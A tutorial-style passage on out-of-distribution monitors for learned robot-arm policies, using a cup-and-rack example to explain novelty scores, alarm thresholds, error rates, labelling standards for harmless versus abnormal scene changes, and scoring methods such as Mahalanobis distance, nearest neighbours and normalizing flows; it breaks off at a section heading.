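# Telling harmless scene changes from abnormal inputs in out-of-distribution monitors for robot manipulation

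## What an out-of-distribution monitor on a robot arm does

An out-of-distribution monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's control software and raises an alarm when the robot's inputs look unlike the data engineers used to build the system. On a robot arm, those inputs are mainly camera images and readings of the joint positions. An alarm typically makes the arm pause, retry or wait for a person. Engineers add monitors because many arms now run on learned programs, which can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. However, homes and workshops constantly change in harmless ways, and a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity will stop the arm for changes such as a new tablecloth.

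### How the arm learns, and where the learning runs out

The *policy* is the learned program that turns camera images and robot state into arm movements. It is usually learned from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person performing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. Each recording pairs observations with the movements the person made. Behavioral cloning trains a neural network on these pairs until it assigns high probability to the person's movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, presents this as ordinary supervised learning, which involves collecting expert demonstrations, choosing a network and a measure of error, and fitting the network to the data. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at the task by the trained policy.

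Most current policies use a single observation to produce an *action chunk*, a short planned sequence of movements. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy takes in a new image. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) states that virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies work this way, and that across a range of settings it outperforms recomputing each movement from scratch. However, the arm spends part of its time acting on an old image. If a policy outputs sixteen movements and the arm executes eight of them at ten per second, nothing that happens on the table can change what the policy has chosen for 0.8 seconds. A monitor that reads every camera frame could still react within that interval, but one that runs only when the policy does could not.

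Policies trained like this fail in unfamiliar scenes because the demonstrations contain no example of what to do there. Sometimes the policy itself causes the unfamiliar scene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leads to observations that no demonstration contains. The next movement is then less accurate, which takes the arm further from anything the expert did. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how such small errors accumulate until the attempt fails.

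In other cases the scene has changed, and how much this matters depends heavily on what changed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered a set of simulated manipulation tasks one factor at a time and tested ten policies on them. One of the stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks and 92.4% with new table and background textures, but only 59.7% when the camera moved and 37.2% when the arm started from a different pose. Several policies did well with extra objects on the table but badly when the target object had moved, which suggests that they had partly memorised where objects stand. The policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) showed the same pattern with higher success rates, reaching 94.05% under changed backgrounds and 60.77% under changed starting poses. The categories differ in difficulty, so the gap is not a pure measure of which changes policies handle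 worst. Even so, some large changes to the image clearly have very little effect on a policy's success rate.

An input is *in-distribution* if it resembles the data used to fit the policy or the monitor, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no more precise agreed definition. It helps to specify which data the input is being compared with, because the policy and the monitor often have different training sets, and an image can be new to one and familiar to the other.

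### The cup and the rack

A robot arm might be taught to pick up a cup from a table and put it in a rack. Its demonstrations all show a bare wooden table, an upright rack at the back, and a cup somewhere in one area near the front edge.

In a *normal case*, the cup is in one of the demonstrated places and the table looks as it did in training, so the arm should work.

Then someone lays a blue mat on the table and puts the cup about a hand's width outside its usual area, still within the arm's reach. The demonstrations don't include this scene, but the task allows it and the cup can still go in the rack. This is a *legal variation*, an unfamiliar scene that the task's rules and operating limits permit and from which the task can be done. Robotics researchers stage such scenes deliberately. In the real-robot tests of *WLA³* (2026), objects move and an unfamiliar tablecloth covers the table,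 while the instruction and success criterion stay the same.

An *abnormal case* is a scene or event that is outside what the task permits, blocks the task, or makes it unsafe. In this example, somebody has knocked the rack over, so there is nowhere to put the cup.

The mat and the fallen rack are both out-of-distribution, but only the rack is a reason to stop. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes a similar distinction with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain the car's makers specified, while a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside that domain but outside what the model learned.

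A policy can still fail on a legal variation. When *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) swapped the positions of two objects in five tasks, success fell to 0% on all five, though the tasks stayed the same and the policies did well on the original layouts. A *benign variation* is a legal variation that the given policy also handles. Deciding what the monitor should do with other legal variations requires labelling rules, which need a separate discussion. For now, assume the cup policy handles the mat.

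### One control step through the monitor

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, built a simple monitor. They ran a finished policy under ordinary conditions and kept the images from a camera on the robot's wrist. They tuned a neural network on those images and used it to turn each one into *features*, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. Comparing features works better than comparing raw images, which have so many pixels that the distances between them are hard to model. The stored features are the monitor's only reference for what is ordinary.

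The same kind of monitor can run on the cup arm. The camera captures an image of the gripper above the table, and the network turns it into features. The monitor finds the stored frame with the nearest features and uses the distance to it as the *novelty score*, which grows as an input becomes less like the fitted data. (There are many other ways to compute a score.) The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, then repeats the process with the next image.

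In an invented example, the monitor stops the arm when the score exceeds 0.30. With the cup in a familiar place, the score is 0.12 and the arm carries on. The blue mat fills half the picture and raises the score to 0.47, so the arm stops unnecessarily. The fallen rack occupies one corner of the picture and raises the score to 0.36, so the arm stops correctly. No threshold would let the arm carry on for the mat but stop it for the rack, because the mat's score is higher.

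Researchers choose the threshold in different ways. Santhanam and colleagues gathered a second set of images, labelled each as fault-free or anomalous, and chose the threshold that best separated the two groups. Another common method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold from the scores of held-out cases, which gives the false-alarm rate a known bound if new cases resemble the held-out ones.

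Designers also choose what the robot does after an alarm. Santhanam and colleagues' robot first pauses for a few seconds, which is enough if a person has only leaned into view. It then tries a small random movement, and after that returns to a starting state from which the policy is likely to succeed. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), the robot instead asks a human expert to describe in words how the new scene corresponds to familiar ones.

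This monitor compares images with other images and does not estimate whether the policy will succeed. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, notes that differences in observations may not always lead to failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, write that pure OOD detectors trigger on any novel situation, even one the policy can handle.

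### Counting the monitor's mistakes

Suppose the builders of the cup arm test their monitor on 100 rollouts and count a rollout as alarmed if the monitor fires at any point. The counts are again invented. The policy can handle all twenty legal variations.

| Kind of case | Rollouts | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 2 | 58 |
| Legal variation | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Abnormal | 20 | 18 | 2 |

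A *positive* is a rollout in which the monitor should raise an alarm, here each of the 20 abnormal rollouts. The *true-positive rate* is the share of positives that set off an alarm, 18 of 20, or 90%. The other two are missed detections. The remaining 80 rollouts are *negatives*, in which the robot should continue. The *true-negative rate* is the share of negatives that pass without an alarm, 64 of 80, or 80%. The other 16 negatives set off *false alarms*. Their share of all negatives is the *false-positive rate*, 20%, which always equals one minus the true-negative rate.

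*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because normal and abnormal rollouts are rarely equal in number. A monitor that never fired would be right in 80 of these 100 rollouts, and the real one is right in 82, so plain accuracy makes them look nearly equivalent. The real monitor's balanced accuracy is 85%, compared with 50% for one that never fired.

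The monitor's 20% false-positive rate combines false alarms in 2 of 60 normal rollouts (about 3%) and 14 of 20 legal variations (70%). If the builders had tested the monitor only on normal and abnormal cases, they would have reported a false-positive rate of 3% and a balanced accuracy of 93%.

A monitor can have passable balanced accuracy and still raise many false alarms. One of the monitors that Römer and colleagues tested, PCA-kmeans, groups the compressed features of successful rollouts into clusters and scores an observation by its distance from the nearest cluster. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.61 over five tasks, but its true-negative rate was 0.24, so it interrupted about three in four successful rollouts.

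Agia and Römer and colleagues count failed rollouts as positives, whatever the scene looked like, so their rates are not directly comparable with rates based on labelled scenes. The number of rollouts is also often small. On a humanoid robot, the monitor in *RAPT* (2026), combined with simple range checks, caught 56 of 63 anomalous runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 6.7%. A second false alarm would have doubled that rate. The false alarm occurred during a deliberately difficult ten-minute run, and longer runs give any monitor more chances to raise one.

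These rates don't measure when the alarm came. An alarm raised after the cup has hit the floor still counts as a true positive, so both groups of researchers also report detection time.

### What each mistake costs

A false alarm interrupts useful work. The arm stops over a cup it could have handled, or runs a recovery routine it did not need. Santhanam and colleagues say the main downside of their system is that the robot sometimes starts to recover when it could have continued.

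Over time, frequent false alarms can also lead people near the robot to ignore the monitor. Abnormal events are much rarer in daily use than in a test set. Suppose the cup arm makes 1,000 attempts, ten of them abnormal, and the monitor has the error rates from the table. It catches nine of the ten and raises 198 false alarms among the other 990, so an operator who responds to every alarm finds a real problem about once in 23 visits. That operator will probably stop hurrying over within a week. Once people dismiss alarms without checking them, the monitor offers little protection, even with a 90% true-positive rate.

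A missed detection lets the robot act on a scene it cannot handle. The arm carries the cup to where an upright rack used to be and releases it with nothing underneath, or presses it down onto the fallen frame. Some misses are worse than others, even though they count equally in an error rate. Sinha and colleagues compare a delivery drone that overlooks a distant bird with one that overlooks a nearby tree. For a manipulator, they say a correct detection can let the robot leave an unfamiliar object alone instead of dropping and damaging it. Römer and colleagues consider a more sensitive monitor worth its extra false alarms where a failure could endanger people or break something expensive, but a plastic cup on a kitchen table probably does not justify many false alarms.

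## Deciding which unfamiliar scenes should raise an alarm

Every error rate in the cup example depends on how people labeled the 100 rollouts. Suppose the builders had decided instead that the monitor should fire on anything unlike the training data. The 20 legal variations would then count as positives, along with the 20 abnormal rollouts. The monitor fired on 32 of those 40, a true-positive rate of 80%. With only the 60 normal rollouts left as negatives, the false-positive rate would fall from 20% to 3%, and balanced accuracy would rise from 85% to 88%. The monitor would be unchanged and would still stop the arm for most harmless changes.

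### Labels before scores

Anyone who chooses the labels after seeing the scores can usually make the monitor look good. Even an honest annotator will probably look harder for something wrong with a scene after learning that it scored 0.47 against a threshold of 0.30.

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) guarded against this in a study of self-driving cars, *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their monitor watches a network that predicts where other vehicles will go, and it should fire only when a wrong prediction makes things worse for the car. For example, it should fire when another vehicle unexpectedly turns into the car's lane, but not when one unexpectedly turns away from it. The researchers labelled 2,568 stretches of driving by hand from plots of the predicted and actual paths, deliberately ignoring the planning costs and likelihoods that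 the competing monitors used. They labelled about 3.5% of the stretches positive.

One version of the monitor had a calculated miss rate below 5% when an anomaly was defined as a cost among the worst 5% of those predicted, but it missed 13.9% of the anomalies in the independent hand labels. The annotators evidently counted more events as harmful than the cost definition covered, although the researchers also blame the small number of positives. Labels computed from the same costs would probably have hidden this difference.

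Builders can label a scene as one that should raise an alarm because it differs from the training data (the novelty standard), because it breaks the task's rules or operating limits (the permission standard), or because the policy would fail in it (the failure standard). These standards often lead to different labels for the same scene.

### The novelty standard

Labelling scenes by their difference from the training data does not require anyone to foresee what might go wrong or collect examples of failure. It is also cautious, because engineers have tested the policy in familiar scenes and know much less about how it behaves elsewhere.

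Scenes differ from the training data by degrees, and there is no natural cut-off for calling one out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested an image classifier on photographs that they brightened step by step. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Those figures don't show where the photographs stopped being in-distribution. Other researchers had tried to settle such questions by asking two people to label images and keeping those that both marked as OOD. Guérin and colleagues object that the images people find difficult may not be the ones a network finds difficult.

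They also tested how useful a perfect OOD detector would be, which they could simulate because they knew which dataset each image came from. Across 27 out-of-distribution datasets and two networks, they measured the share of the network's errors that this detector would reject. Some datasets contained only objects the network had never learned to name, so every answer was wrong and the detector rejected them all. Even with these datasets, the median share of errors rejected was below 93%, because the detector let through the network's mistakes on familiar images. On brightened, blurred or pixelated images, the detector rejected a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

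Those results are for image classifiers. A monitor on a robot arm can make the same two kinds of mistake, though the percentages won't carry over. A perfect novelty detector would stop the cup arm for the blue mat every time and never for a fumbled grasp in a familiar scene.

### The permission standard

Safety engineers start from the conditions a system was built for, which they call its *operational design domain*. The term comes from driving, where the standard SAE J3016 defines it as the conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including limits on place, time of day and traffic (quoted in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, 2026). Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims are conditional on this domain, so nobody can assume they hold outside it.

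For a robot arm, the equivalent is a list of what may be on the table, where it may stand, and who may be nearby. The builders can write this list before they train anything, and it stays valid when they retrain the policy. Two people can check a scene against it without running the robot.

The list has to be precise, though. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the domain using statements about measurable attributes, and warns that descriptions in ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, two annotators could disagree about whether a table with a spoon on it satisfies "the table should be reasonably clear." A deeper difficulty, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) raises, is that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely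 because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions.

A scene can also fall outside a system's operating conditions without causing a failure. Dario and colleagues wrote down the operating conditions for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, including limits on the aircraft's distance and angles. They found that only about 64% of the 12,212 images in an existing training set lay within those limits, and removed the rest before training the network.

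They then built a monitor that rejected any image taken outside the permitted limits. In their test, being outside the limits was a poor predictor of failure. The monitor rejected about a fifth of 2,212 test images, but the network had been right on more than three-quarters of the rejected images. The monitor also caught less than a quarter of the network's errors, because the rest occurred on images taken within the limits.

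### The failure standard

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should reject the inputs on which the model is wrong, however familiar they look. They define a model's *scope* as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output and $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer. A perfect monitor accepts everything inside the scope and rejects everything *out-of-model-scope*. The term is not yet settled, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies it to inputs that fail to activate the internal features on which the network's output relies. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts Guérin and colleagues' definition and notes that training sets often contain inputs the model gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues found that one of their networks misclassified 127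 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out while fitting a simple monitor, it caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with no real loss of precision.

The definition is harder to apply to a robot arm than to an image classifier. A photograph of a cat has a correct label, but many different movements can lead to a cup in a rack, so a single movement usually can't be marked right or wrong, and builders have to judge whole attempts. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that a model's competence depends on how the robot uses it, so it has to be measured by performance on the task.

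In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count a new set of scenes as OOD only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training. They call this *task-driven* OOD detection. They applied it to an arm that learned in simulation to lift mugs. The cost of an attempt was 0 if the arm lifted the mug 10 cm without the gripper's palm touching it, and 1 otherwise. The training method guaranteed, with 99% confidence, that the average cost on mugs like those in training was at most 0.10.

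To test new scenes, they run the policy $n$ times and calculate

$$\Delta = \text{average new cost} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2n}} - 0.10$$

The square root is an allowance for luck in a small sample, and $\delta'$ is the accepted risk that the allowance is too small. The new scenes are OOD if $\Delta$ is above zero. If the total risk is 5% and the guarantee already uses 1%, $\delta'$ is 0.04. After one failed attempt, the allowance is 1.27 and $\Delta$ is 1 − 1.27 − 0.10, or −0.37, so one failure is not enough to classify the scenes as OOD. After three failures in three attempts, the allowance is 0.73 and $\Delta$ is 0.17, which is enough. A mirror-image test can show that the new scenes are no harder than training. If neither test is conclusive, the result is "unknown".

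On a real arm, the detectors declared bowls OOD after only three grasp attempts. The researchers also spread mugs over increasingly wide areas, from 0.1 to 0.5 metres across, and the detectors declared OOD only at 0.5 metres. In separate drone simulations, two common novelty detectors also raised alarms for changes that did not affect performance, while the task-driven detectors did not.

This is close to what a builder wants for labeling test scenes, but it comes too late to monitor a single attempt, because the cost is known only when the attempt is over. The label also depends on what the cost includes. With the mug cost, an arm that knocked over a glass on its way to a clean lift would score a perfect 0. Each label applies to only one policy. Guérin and colleagues note that a different network has a different scope, so builders who retrain the policy have to test again.

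### Crossing permission with success

Whether a scene is permitted and whether the robot succeeds in it are separate facts, so it makes sense to record both. The decision to raise an alarm need not depend on novelty, though novelty is still useful for choosing which scenes to test.

| | Policy succeeds | Policy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | Carry on. An alarm here is a false alarm. *Example: the blue mat.* | Pause and ask for help, then keep the recording as possible training data. *Example: a glass cup that the gripper keeps missing.* |
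| **Not permitted** | Stop, even though the attempt would have worked. *Example: a kitchen knife beside the rack, which the arm happens to miss.* | Stop at once and wait for a person to clear the scene. *Example: the fallen rack.* |

A scene is "permitted" here if the rules allow it and the task can be done from it, as in the definition of a legal variation. The top row also includes normal cases, since a policy that fumbles a cup needs help whether or not the cup is familiar.

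A request for help is less urgent than an emergency stop and leads to a different response. The glass cup poses no immediate danger, so the arm can back away and leave it standing, and a person can rack it by hand or steer the arm through the movement when convenient. If this happens often, the builders should collect demonstrations with glass cups. Sinha and colleagues caution that adding recordings to the training set may not be enough for very rare failures, and that robot fleets produce more data than anyone can store or label. Failures in permitted scenes seem a sensible place to start collecting data, because the robot is supposed to handle those scenes.

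An emergency stop has to take effect immediately, and the arm should not restart by itself while the hazard remains. The stop must also be planned so that it doesn't cause harm. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone whose emergency landing must not end on a busy road. Similarly, an arm that freezes while holding a cup over someone's hand should at least keep its grip closed.

Many monitors have only one kind of alarm. Builders can still use the table by counting an alarm as correct in every cell except the top left, but they should report each cell separately. Otherwise a monitor that catches every fallen rack and misses every glass cup could get the same overall score as one that does the reverse.

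### A recoloured object

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor partly on Push-T, a simulated task in which a policy pushes a blue T-shaped block into a green T-shaped slot. Their monitor is a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's next camera and position-sensor readings from its recent readings and actions. The researchers trained it only on ordinary rollouts and used its uncertainty about the next prediction as the novelty score.

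The test used 512 ordinary rollouts and 2,048 "failure" rollouts, 512 for each of four changes: recolouring the block orange, recolouring it green, halving its friction, and removing its friction. The paper describes all four as disturbances applied "to force failure". Scores were generally higher on the changed rollouts.

Labelling attempts with an orange block as "failures" is correct under the failure standard only if the policy failed every time. If it sometimes pushed the block into the slot, an alarm on one of those successful attempts would still count as a correct detection. The paper's formal definition doesn't separate these cases, because it treats any attempt that differs enough from ordinary ones as an anomalous failure. A green block is a more plausible cause of trouble than an orange one, because it has the same colour name as the slot.

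The same paper lists background colour changes among the "benign" shifts that may set off false alarms. This is consistent if the policy has to find the block and can ignore the background, but only rollouts can show whether it does. Farid and colleagues' grasping paper uses a colour change as its example of something a monitor should ignore, assuming that the policy is insensitive to colour. Their own policies meet this assumption because they work from depth images, which record distance but not colour. The OpenVLA-OFT policy uses colour images, yet new table and background textures lowered its success rate only slightly in Fei and colleagues' tests.

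So "colour change" should not have its own label. If the cup arm's rules allow cups of any colour, a red cup is permitted, and rollouts are used to decide whether the arm carries on or asks for help. If the job were to sort cups by colour, repainting a cup could change the task.

### A passing hand, clutter and an oily cup

A hand in the workspace is not permitted, whatever the policy would have done, and nobody should run the policy to find out whether it would hit the hand. If a hand crosses the workspace for two seconds, the label should cover those two seconds, not the whole attempt. An alarm during that time is correct, but an alarm ten seconds later, when the table is clear again, is false.

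Whether background clutter should raise an alarm depends on where it is. A newspaper at the far end of the table or a plate in the corner is acceptable, but a tall jug between the cup and the rack should raise an alarm because the arm could knock it over. Marking off a corridor that must stay clear is nearly as easy as forbidding all clutter and much less restrictive, since a total ban would stop the arm in most real kitchens.

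Changes in friction are hard to label from images. A cup with a film of oil on it can look identical to a dry one, so the scene would count as normal under a camera-based novelty standard. The rules also permit it, since an oily cup is still a cup and can still go in the rack. But if the cup slips out of the gripper in most attempts, the robot should ask for help. Annotators can know about the oil only if whoever staged the scene recorded it. A monitor might detect the change if it uses more than single images. Ward and colleagues' world model, which also takes in the robot's movements, gave higher scores when the friction changed.

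Rare but ordinary behaviour can be just as misleading. In Ward and colleagues' second dataset, a person remotely steered a two-armed robot to plug in data-centre cables. The monitor's uncertainty rose during abandoned attempts to grab a cable. These attempts made up only a small part of the training data, and Ward and colleagues do not count them as failures.

### A forbidden object that the policy avoids

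The permission and failure standards disagree most sharply about the kitchen knife beside the rack. The arm misses the knife and puts the cup in the rack, so an alarm would be a mistake under the failure standard.

Dario and colleagues' runway tests contain a similar conflict. Their written operating conditions exclude fog, but the network still handled about 71% of images correctly in the thickest of three simulated fogs. A monitor that compared simple properties such as brightness with the training images rejected nearly 95% of the foggy images. For two-thirds of all the foggy images, the network was right and the monitor rejected the image. They count those rejections as lost availability because the network was right, but under their own operating conditions nobody should have been relying on it in fog. They consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare in practice.

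For the knife, the permission standard should take precedence. A few successful attempts are weak evidence about the next one, and the builders forbade knives because of what happens when the arm touches one. If knives are common near the rack and can be shown to be harmless there, the builders should change the written rule and relabel every affected scene rather than make an exception for one test case.

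### A labelling rule for the cup and the rack

The rule below assumes that whoever stages a scene records what they put where, including anything a camera can't see. Two annotators work from that record and the video, independently of each other and without seeing any monitor scores. The measurements are invented.

1. Mark the scene *permitted* only while all of these statements are true:
   - One empty, undamaged cup stands upright in the taped 60 by 40 cm area, or the arm is carrying it. Its colour, pattern and material do not matter.
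   - The rack is upright, within 2 cm of its marks, and has a free slot.
   - No part of a person or animal is within the arm's reach.
   - Nothing else stands between the taped area and the rack. A flat mat or cloth may cover the table, and crockery or paper may lie elsewhere on it. Nothing on the table is sharp, hot, electrical or full of liquid.
   - An operator steering the arm can complete the task from the starting scene without hitting anything.
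2. If a statement is false, note which one and the times between which it was false. Label that interval *abnormal: stop*. Do not run further rollouts to see what the policy would do.
3. If every statement is true throughout, compare the staging record with the list of conditions in the demonstrations. Label the scene *normal* if everything is on the list and *legal variation* if anything is not.
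4. For each permitted scene, record the results of ten rollouts with the current policy. Label the scene *continue* after nine or ten successes and *ask for help* after six or fewer. Seven or eight successes mean *unclear*, and the scene stays out of the error rates until more rollouts settle it.

The operator's test in step 1 separates what the task allows from what this arm can physically do. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) makes the same distinction for a robot that works through a fixed entry point into an organ. Its testing method keeps an input only if the task allows it and at least one motor command can achieve it within the robot's movement and safety limits.

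Ten rollouts are a compromise, and builders who need more certainty will need to run more. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will get nine or ten successes in about 91% of such tests, while one with a true rate of only 60% will do so in about 5%. Builders should also record the policy's version number with each result, since retraining makes the results of step 4 out of date. The answers to step 1 remain valid as long as the arm and the rules stay the same.

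Annotators don't have to guess whether the policy will handle the scene, so the procedure avoids Guérin and colleagues' objection to human judgements of difficulty. Annotators can still disagree about step 1, for instance when a cup stands halfway across the tape. The builders should then make the statement more exact ("the whole base is inside the tape") and relabel every scene it affects before anyone computes a score.

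## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A running monitor has no labels for which of the cup arm's scenes should raise an alarm, so it has to rely on its novelty score. One way to compute that score is to measure the distance to the nearest stored frame. Most other methods also start with a model that engineers fit to ordinary observations, but they use different models and measure poor fit in different ways.

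In the formulas below, $z$ is the list of features for a new observation, $d$ is the length of that list, and $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the features of $N$ stored training frames.

### Fitting the score to successes alone

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, present FAIL-Detect, a useful reference design. They fit their scores only to successful attempts, because failures are too varied to list in advance. When one of their policies tried to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. Collecting failures also takes a lot of work. An earlier project they cite trained a failure classifier on about 2,000 recorded attempts. Successful demonstrations already exist, since the policy learned from them.

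FAIL-Detect first turns the camera images into features and joins them to the robot's state. The resulting list has 274 numbers in three of the four simulated tasks and as many as 6,732 on a real robot. A score model reduces the list to one number, using only the two latest observations so that it doesn't overfit to past trajectories. The monitor compares this number with a threshold that varies over the rollout. Because scoring and thresholding are separate, a builder can replace one without changing the other.

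Anyone who copies this design should first check the successful recordings against the written rules for the task. If a person's hand appears in some of those recordings, the monitor will probably treat hands as ordinary.

### Mahalanobis distance

A simple model of the stored features consists of their average, $\mu$, and their covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a new observation is from the average, relative to that spread:

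$$s(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Suppose each cup-arm frame has only two features, which vary independently and average zero in training. The first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. A new frame at (3, 0) scores 1.5. A frame at (0, 2) is closer to the average but scores 4, because the second feature varies much less in training.

Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed this kind of score in 2018 for image classifiers, with a separate average for each class of image. The score is still common in robotics, often as a baseline for newer methods. Agia tried several alternatives for one such baseline and found that the Mahalanobis distance was the most stable.

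The score takes little compute, but it is hard to fit when there are many features. For $d$ features, the covariance matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, which is 37,675 for 274 features and about 22.7 million for 6,732. With fewer frames than features, the matrix has no inverse. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) avoids this with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with a smaller set of combinations along which the training data vary most. It keeps 64 combinations, which preserve 95% of the variance. But a new object could change exactly the combinations that PCA discarded because they barely varied in training.

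A single average also works only when the data form a single cloud. The cup arm's frames form at least two, one for reaching towards the cup and one for releasing it over the rack. A frame halfway between them might resemble nothing in the demonstrations and still score close to zero. *Act, Think or Abstain* therefore fits a *Gaussian mixture*, which models the data as several clouds, each with its own average and covariance, and calculates the input's distance to each cloud.

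### Distance to the nearest stored frames

A *nearest-neighbour* score keeps all the training features and makes no assumption about the shape of the data. In O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, the score is the average distance to the $k$ closest stored frames:

$$s_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(z)} \lVert z - z_j \rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(z)$ is the set of those $k$ frames. They used $k = 10$ and found that the choice of $k$ made little difference to the task success of the policies they later trained with the score. The cup arm's monitor used $k = 1$. *Act, Think or Abstain* also uses $k = 1$, to keep isolated, uncommon states detectable. With $k = 1$, a single bad recorded frame, such as one with a hand over the table, can make every similar frame look familiar.

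The search takes longer as the collection grows. Fifty 20-second demonstrations at ten frames a second give 10,000 frames. If each frame has 512 features, an exhaustive search compares about five million pairs of numbers per new image, which a modern processor can do easily. A fleet with ten million stored frames would need a thousand times as many comparisons, or an approximate search.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis compared this score with others on two simulated benchmarks and two real two-armed tasks, removing a pen lid and handling an ethernet cable. They reported the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Nearest-neighbour distance averaged 0.82, compared with 0.71 for Mahalanobis distance on the same features. For individual frames, the figures fell to 0.67 and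 0.58, partly because early frames of a failing rollout often look like those of a successful one. Every score did worst on the pen lid task, because the gripper grasped the lid correctly and then slipped, which is hard to see.

These AUROCs measure how well a score predicts failure. They don't show how the score treats unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle.

### Distance to a cluster centre

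Storing a few typical points is cheaper than storing every frame. *K-means* sorts the training features into $K$ groups and keeps only the centre $c_k$ of each. PCA-kmeans, which raised so many false alarms in Römer and colleagues' tests, does this after compressing the features with PCA, written $P$ here:

$$s(z) = \min_{k} \lVert P(z) - c_k \rVert$$

Xu and colleagues used 64 centres, so each new observation needs only 64 distance calculations, however large the training set is. But the distance doesn't account for how spread out the group around each centre is. An observation two units from the centre may be ordinary in a loose group of reaching movements but very odd in a tight group of releases.

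### Kernel density

*Kernel density estimation* places a small bump over every stored frame and adds up the bumps at the new observation. With Gaussian bumps of width $h$, and leaving out a constant, the score is

$$s(z) = -\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)\right)$$

The only parameter to choose is $h$. A stored frame at a distance of $2h$ contributes 14% as much as an identical one, and a frame at $4h$ contributes 0.03%, so the score is a softer version of nearest-neighbour distance. Like that distance, it takes longer to compute as more frames are stored. It also becomes unreliable with hundreds of features, because most frames are then far from one another and the result depends heavily on $h$.

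Kernel density estimation seems to be rare in monitors that score what a robot sees. *KDPE* (2025) uses it instead to choose among the movements that a policy proposes. The paper suggests in its discussion of limitations that the estimated density might also help detect when the robot has entered unfamiliar states, but leaves this for later work.

### Normalizing flows and flow matching

A neural network can learn a density instead of building it from stored frames. A *normalizing flow* is a reversible function $f$ that reshapes the training data into a standard Gaussian cloud. The density of a new input follows from where it lands in that cloud:

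$$p(x) = p_{Z}(f(x)) \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second factor corrects for stretching. If a single feature has a standard deviation of 2, the flow can halve its values. A value of zero then maps to a point where the Gaussian density is 0.40, and multiplying by the correction of 0.5 gives a true density of 0.20. The novelty score is $-\log p(x)$. Glow (2018), a well-known flow, was designed to generate images.

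Xu and colleagues tested a score of this type, lopO, which uses a continuous flow. Its correction has to be added up along the whole path from data to noise and is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They therefore introduced *logpZO*, which drops the correction.

1. Take an observation $O$ and some random Gaussian noise $Z$, and train a network $f_\theta$ to predict the direction from one to the other at any point along the straight line between them: $f_\theta(O + s(Z-O),\, s) \approx Z - O$, for $s$ between 0 and 1.
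2. At run time, take one full step from the new observation: $\hat{Z} = O + f_\theta(O, 0)$.
3. Use the squared length $\lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$ as the score.

Xu and colleagues explain that a familiar observation should land near typical noise, while an unfamiliar one should land further out. The single step complicates this explanation. If training draws the noise independently of the observation, the network's input at $s = 0$ carries no information about which noise sample it is paired with. The network's best prediction then leads to the average noise, which is zero. On that reading, logpZO is closer to a prediction error than to a density, since it grows wherever the network hasn't learned to make that prediction.

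The score was fast enough for real-time use, taking 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card.

### A flow that takes the robot's state into account

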